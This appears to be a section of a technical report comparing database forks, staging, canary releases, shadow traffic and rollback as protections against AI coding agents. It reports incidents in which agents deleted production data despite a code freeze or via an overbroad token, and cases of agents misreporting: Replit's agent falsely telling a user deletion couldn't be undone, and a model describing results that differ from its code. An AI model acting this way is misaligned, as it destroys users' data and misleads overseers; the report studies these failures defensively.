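The gate has to examine the steps and their effects, not the agent's summary of them. peralice found that Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sometimes gave different numbers from those in its code. The reviewer should also look for steps that depend on a server's name, the date or the amount of traffic, because these could still behave differently when replayed on production.

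Some work can't be replayed, such as a repair in which each step depends on what the last one revealed. When an agent re-runs such work, the operator can restrict its changes to the tables that the rehearsed plan changed and limit the number of rows per step. If the agent tries anything else, it has to stop and rehearse the new step on a fresh fork.

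## How forks compare with staging environments and canary releases

Limits on what an agent may change only work if the agent has no other route to production. Replit's agent had one in July 2025, when it deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The agent ran destructive commands anyway after some of its queries came back empty, and removed records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion, but he recovered the data himself. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was only a demo, though Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

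The freeze consisted of instructions to the agent. SaaStr says it warned the agent eleven times in capital letters and that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. SaaStr also hadn't realised that its app's preview and live versions shared a database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

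A staging environment would have prevented the loss if the agent had held passwords only for staging. The agent would have emptied a table of test records, which Lemkin could have refilled. The test data wouldn't have had to resemble production data, because the protection would have come entirely from the agent's lack of access to production.

On a fork, the comparison would have shown records for about 1,200 executives before the commands and none after, and almost any gate would have blocked that change. But the agent never proposed the deletion as a plan. It improvised the commands in the middle of other work, and if it had been given a fork but kept its write access to production, it could still have run them on production. A fork therefore protects production only if the agent can't write to production directly, as in PostgresAI's design.

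A canary release would hardly have helped, because even if Replit had given a new version of the app to only 5% of users, all users would still have depended on one database, and deleting it would have affected everyone.

### What Replit does now

Replit now gives every app two databases. The agent can change the development database but not the production one, which it reads through a read-only replica. When the user publishes the app, Replit applies the development database's structural changes to the production database.

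The agent can still affect production through changes it makes in development. Suppose it renames a column from `phone` to `mobile` there. If the user doesn't confirm the change as a rename when publishing, Replit drops the old column and its data. Losing test records might not matter, but production would lose every customer's phone number. Separate databases don't prevent this, because publishing is the approved way to apply development changes to production.

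Replit therefore also offers a preview on a temporary, isolated copy of production, with the new structure already applied. The user could see on that copy that the `mobile` column is empty. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. The user therefore builds the app with a staging database and can use a fork to decide whether to publish it. The preview is optional, so someone in a hurry can approve the change without one.

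### A staging task that reached production

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in the staging environment. It used an access token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the data. Much of this coverage relies on the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane.

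Unlike SaaStr, PocketOS had a separate staging environment for its agent. The separation failed because the token worked in both staging and production. Replacing staging with a perfect fork would not have helped, since the agent could have made the same call to Railway from the fork.

A copy can also contain links to the original. In September 2026, TechRadar's *'I broke something'* described an agent that had to rebuild a test copy of a developer's files. The copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but in this case pointed to the live files. When the agent cleared out the old copy, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is weak evidence for the exact numbers, but links create the same problem in BranchFS.

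Replit's own copying feature once had a similar fault. Under its older system, copying an app also copied the address of the app's database, so the original and the copy shared live data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026.

### Why staging drifts and what a fork leaves out

A staging environment usually starts out close to production and then diverges from it. Engineers fix an urgent fault in production and forget to make the same fix in staging. Customers enter values that nobody thought to put in the test data, and production tables grow while their staging versions stay small. Engineers can easily postpone the patching and synchronising that Thoughtworks described, because staging keeps running without it.

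Production is also hard to imitate because it often runs several versions of the code at once. Google's *Testing for Reliability*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, explains that releases happen in stages, so production deliberately doesn't match any single version. User-facing programs and the ones behind them are often updated on different schedules, so a staging environment with the newest version of everything may test a combination that no customer uses yet.

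The advantage of a fork is that its contents, copied minutes before the test, have had little time to drift from production. A fork of the retailer's database has this morning's rows, including the goods sold in cases of 12 that a tidy set of test data might have left out. But a database fork doesn't include the version of the ordering program that production runs, or the settings of the servers around it. If the operator connects the fork to last month's ordering program, the test is out of date even though the data are current. The fork's data also start to drift as soon as it is made, so a fork kept for a month has the same problem as a staging environment.

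A fork doesn't copy live load either, so locking problems like those in the Postgres examples may not appear on an idle fork. The operator can add artificial requests, but Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that these cover a program's code better than the states it can be in. For example, they may miss the effects of full caches or sudden changes in user behavior. A fork partly helps because it starts from a real state, but the operator still has to guess the traffic. The chapter also warns that artificial load on a billing system could charge real customers, so the load test needs the same stubs as the dry run.

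### How canary analysis works

A canary release tests a change under real load, so engineers don't have to guess the load. They compare the part of the service that has the change, the canary, with a part that doesn't, the control. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. Engineers have to measure the canary and the control separately, because an overall failure rate of 1% could easily be mistaken for ordinary noise.

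The control needs to run at the same time as the canary. If engineers compare a service before and after a change, they might mistake the difference between weekend and Monday traffic for an effect of the change. The time of day matters too, because performance faults usually appear only under heavy load. A canary that runs from 3 to 4 a.m. might use real traffic and still miss a lock that would stop the shop at noon.

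Google also recommends choosing only a few measurements, perhaps a dozen at most, that reflect problems users would notice. Failed requests and slow responses are good choices. Processor use is a poor choice for a website because it can rise without harming users, and people will ignore or switch off a canary that keeps raising false alarms.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system that makes these comparisons at Google, which at the time evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. A separate tool applies each change to a small part of a service, then calls the analysis service. The analysis service fetches measurements for the canary and the control, runs a statistical test on each pair, and returns a pass or a fail. One failed check normally fails the whole change, unless the analysis service has learned that this failure is typical for the system.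 It only tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, so it could pass a change to a service that was already failing.

If engineers keep retrying a dangerous change, the service eventually learns to treat the bad behaviour as normal and stops flagging it. A person will probably get suspicious after a few failures, but an agent told to finish a release might retry dozens of times. The operator should limit an agent's retries or exclude them from the data the service learns from.

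It is hard to measure how much harm canaries prevent, because the outages they prevent never happen. Davidovič and Beyer's team considered ignoring some failed verdicts to see the effect, but expected no clear signal because luck affects how bad an outage gets. They instead studied large outages that the service had missed but could have caught with another feature. They believe the service has probably prevented hundreds of serious incidents, and they report noticeably more incident reviews among teams that don't use it, though those teams may differ in other ways. According to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, the navigation app Waze estimated that canaries could prevent a quarter of its incidents. All of these figures come from companies assessing their own practices.

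Interest in canaries has also grown with AI-written code. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* presents them as a way to keep bad code from customers as AI tools write more of the code. Dauginis and Chen, who wrote the paper, work at CloudKitchens, which uses a canary for over 80% of its service releases.

### How many requests a canary needs

Suppose a change makes each request fail with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that a canary with *n* requests sees at least one failure is:

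1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one request in a thousand fails, the canary needs about 2,995 requests for a 95% chance of at least one failure. A shop that gets 10,000 requests an hour and sends 5% of them to the canary would need about six hours to collect that many. Google's analysis service needs at least five minutes of data, which is plenty for a service with millions of users. In five minutes, this shop's canary would receive about 42 requests, and the chance that at least one of them failed would be 4%.

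Engineers can also see a failure more easily than they can tell what caused it. Suppose 0.1% of requests already fail on the control and the change doubles this to 0.2%. In 2,995 requests, the engineers would expect six failures on the canary instead of three, but a harmless change would produce six or more about 8% of the time. To tell the two rates apart with roughly a 5% chance of error either way, they need about 16,000 requests on the canary, even if the control is large enough to make its own failure rate certain. That would take the shop 32 hours. Spotify, which sells software for phased releases, accordingly describes the canary stage as a search for obvious harm, such as a crash rate five times the normal rate.

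The formula also assumes that the canary's requests are a fair sample of the work the change will handle. If a fault occurs only in the nightly ordering job, daytime requests won't reveal it, however many there are. Google advises running a canary of a background job for at least as long as the job takes to complete one unit of work.

Faults that damage shared data are even harder for a canary to catch. Google distinguishes requests that fail from requests that damage data a later user will read, and warns that engineers may be unable to reproduce the second kind by repeating only the failed request. If the canary writes wrong prices into a database that it shares with the control, customers on the control will see them too. Both groups get worse, so comparing them shows little difference and the canary may pass. Google therefore describes a canary as "structured user acceptance" and not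 really a test. A fork is much better at finding this kind of fault, because the operator can compare the fork with an original that the plan couldn't change.

### Actions without a small first portion

A canary release limits harm by exposing a small part of the service to a change first and stopping if that part fails. An agent that deletes the only production database can't try the deletion on a small part first. If one such deletion in a thousand is a mistake, a single deletion has a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, and by then the database is gone.

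Some actions that look system-wide can be tried on a small part of the system first. Google describes a change to YouTube's caching settings that its engineers were fairly sure was safe. They applied it everywhere, and YouTube stopped working properly for 13 minutes. They could have tried the setting on a few servers first. Similarly, an agent can email a price increase to 50 customers before emailing the rest, or delete old records for one branch of a company before the others.

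If the action can't be divided, the agent may be able to put a reversible step before it. Before dropping a table that seems unused, for example, it can rename the table and wait a week. Any program that tries to use the table that week will fail, and the agent can quickly restore the old name. Unlike a canary, the rename affects every user of the table at once, but it replaces a permanent loss with a short outage. The agent could still miss a program that reads the table once a quarter.

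Railway has added a similar delay. The company told users, according to Tom's Hardware, that deletions made in its dashboard had a 48-hour waiting period, but deletions made through its API, which the PocketOS agent used, took effect immediately. API deletions now wait 48 hours too. This safeguard works without predicting what the agent will do, but somebody has to notice the deletion within the 48 hours.

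### Shadow traffic and rollback

Shadow traffic, which Google calls teeing, can give a fork the load that an ordinary dry run lacks. The retailer could send copies of the morning's requests to both production and a fork with the new rule, then compare response times. Writes would go only to the fork, as long as the copied requests can't reach production's payment service or message queues. The fork also shouldn't share a cache with production. In Google's example, requests from one system fill the cache for the other, so the new version looks faster than it is.

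Production and the fork also diverge as the test runs. Suppose a product is sold out in production but in stock on the fork. A customer sees the production page and leaves, so the fork never receives the order the customer would have placed after seeing its page. Shadow traffic can therefore show how the new version handles today's requests, but not how customers would respond to what it returns.

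When the requests are tasks for an agent, the operator gives a new version of the agent the same tasks as the current one, records the actions it proposes and carries out none of them. For tasks with several steps, the new version still needs a fork to act on.

Rollback limits the damage after somebody notices a problem, but it doesn't reveal problems in advance. It works best for program versions and settings. In a blue/green deployment, the operator pays for two complete installations and moves traffic to the new one. To roll back, the operator returns traffic to the old one. But if both installations write to the same database, switching back leaves every wrong row in place.

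Restoring the database to an earlier state also erases the real orders placed since then, as publishing an outdated fork would, and it can't take back messages or payments already sent. A waiting period like Railway's may be too short to catch harm that develops slowly. The retailer's shelves emptied in the second week, long after a 48-hour window would have closed.

The two deletions show that an operator shouldn't rely on an untested rollback. Lemkin had a working rollback but nearly didn't use it because the agent had told him it didn't exist, and PocketOS lost its backups along with its data. In a dry run, the operator can test the rollback by running the plan on the fork, then running the undo steps and comparing the result with the original. Restoring a backup on separate storage would also show whether the backup survives the loss of the server.

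### Which method can reveal which failure

The table describes how each method performs when set up carefully. Rollback has no column because it can only repair a failure that someone has already found.

| Failure | Staging environment | Fork with a gate | Shadow traffic | Canary release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Only if the test data contain the values that cause it | Usually, if a check covers the affected rows | Sometimes, by comparing answers | Sometimes, after real data have changed |
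| Lock or load | Only at realistic size and load | Only with added load and matching servers | Often, on matching servers | Often, if it runs at peak time |
| Outside service | Some errors, through the provider's test mode | Only failures that a stub imitates | No, because the calls must be blocked | Yes, for the real calls it makes |
| Human reaction | No | No | No | Partly, among the people it affects |
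| Slow harm | Rarely | Only if a simulation includes the cause | Only technical faults, if it runs long enough | Only if it runs long enough |
| Changed agent behaviour | Weak evidence | Weak evidence for a re-run; replay avoids most of the problem | Partly, from proposed actions | Yes, on the tasks it includes |

A canary release has the widest coverage, but it exposes failures by letting them harm real users or data. That harm may be worth accepting when testing an agent's behaviour, because a canary doesn't rely on the agent acting the same way on a fork as in production.

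Staging is still useful, though it compares poorly in the table. An agent can build and break things there freely without access to personal data or a production password, and many faults are simple enough to appear on any data. The operator can then reserve the fork for plans that already work in staging.

### When a gate pays for itself

An operator can estimate the value of a gate from the following quantities. Let *h* be the share of plans that would do harm, *L* the average loss from a harmful plan, *m* the share of harmful plans that the gate misses, *a* the share of safe plans that it wrongly blocks, *F* the cost of each false alarm, and *c* the cost of running the gate once. The expected losses per plan are:

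Without a gate: hL

With a gate: hmL + (1 − h)aF + c

This leaves out the cost of replacing the harmful plans that the gate blocks. The gate is worth having if the harm it prevents, h(1 − m)L, is greater than the cost of false alarms plus the running cost.

The illustration below uses rates from PostgresAI's replay, in which 13 of 391 changes were harmful, with one missed and one possible false alarm. The costs are invented, at $200 for a false alarm and $30 for each dry run with its review. The second and third columns keep the error rates but assume that only one plan in a thousand is harmful.

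| Expected cost per plan | 13 in 391 harmful, $20,000 loss | 1 in 1,000 harmful, $20,000 loss | 1 in 1,000 harmful, $500,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a gate | $665 | $20 | $500 |
| With a gate: missed harms | $51 | $2 | $38 |
| With a gate: false alarms | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| With a gate: running cost | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Total with a gate | $82 | $32 | $69 |

In the first column, the gate would still be clearly worthwhile if it caught only 67% of harmful plans, the low end of the rough interval for PostgresAI's result, though the total would rise to about $250. The harm rate matters much more. If one plan in a thousand is harmful, the gate pays for itself only if the average loss is above about $33,000. A company that doesn't know its harm rate can start by running the gate on every plan for a few months and counting the harmful ones it catches.

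False alarms do little harm in this table because the gate blocked so few safe changes. A gate that combines many checks could block many more. If each of 20 independent checks wrongly blocks 0.5% of safe plans, together they block almost 10%. Google expects engineers to complain loudly if a test system wrongly rejects one change in ten, but perhaps not at all if it rejects one in a hundred. False alarms do more harm than causing complaints if they teach people to override the gate, because a larger share of harmful plans then gets through. Davidovič and Beyer report cases in which engineers ignored a failed canary and released a broken version.

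A guaranteed loss of $500 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $500,000 also average out to the same amount. A small company that couldn't survive the larger loss should be willing to pay more than the calculated amount for the gate.

### When a canary should follow the dry run

A fork is most useful for plans that could damage data in ways that are hard to undo, such as deleting records, changing a table's structure or correcting many accounts at once. It is less useful for a change to the wording of a web page, which a canary can test on a few users and a rollback can remove in seconds. If a plan depends on both the data and the outside world, a canary after the dry run may reveal harms that the fork couldn't.

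The value of adding a canary can be estimated in the same way. Suppose the canary exposes 5% of the possible loss and has an 80% chance of stopping a harmful plan there. Four times out of five, 5% of the loss from harms the gate missed would remain, and otherwise all of it would, for an average of 24%. In the first column of the table this reduces $51 to about $12, so the canary is worth up to $39 per plan. In the second column it would save little more than a dollar. If a plan can't be divided, the canary saves nothing because the exposed share is 100%.

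The operator also has to choose the canary's share based on the suspected harm. The retailer could apply the new rule to 5% of its products, chosen at random. The supplier that would receive 90 small orders a week under the full release, instead of 20 large ones, would then receive perhaps 24 orders a week and have little reason to slow down. The canary's measurements would all look good, and deliveries would fail only after the full release. If the retailer instead applied the rule to everything it buys from that supplier, the supplier would receive all 90 orders. The delays would show up in the second week, while other suppliers' goods stayed in stock.
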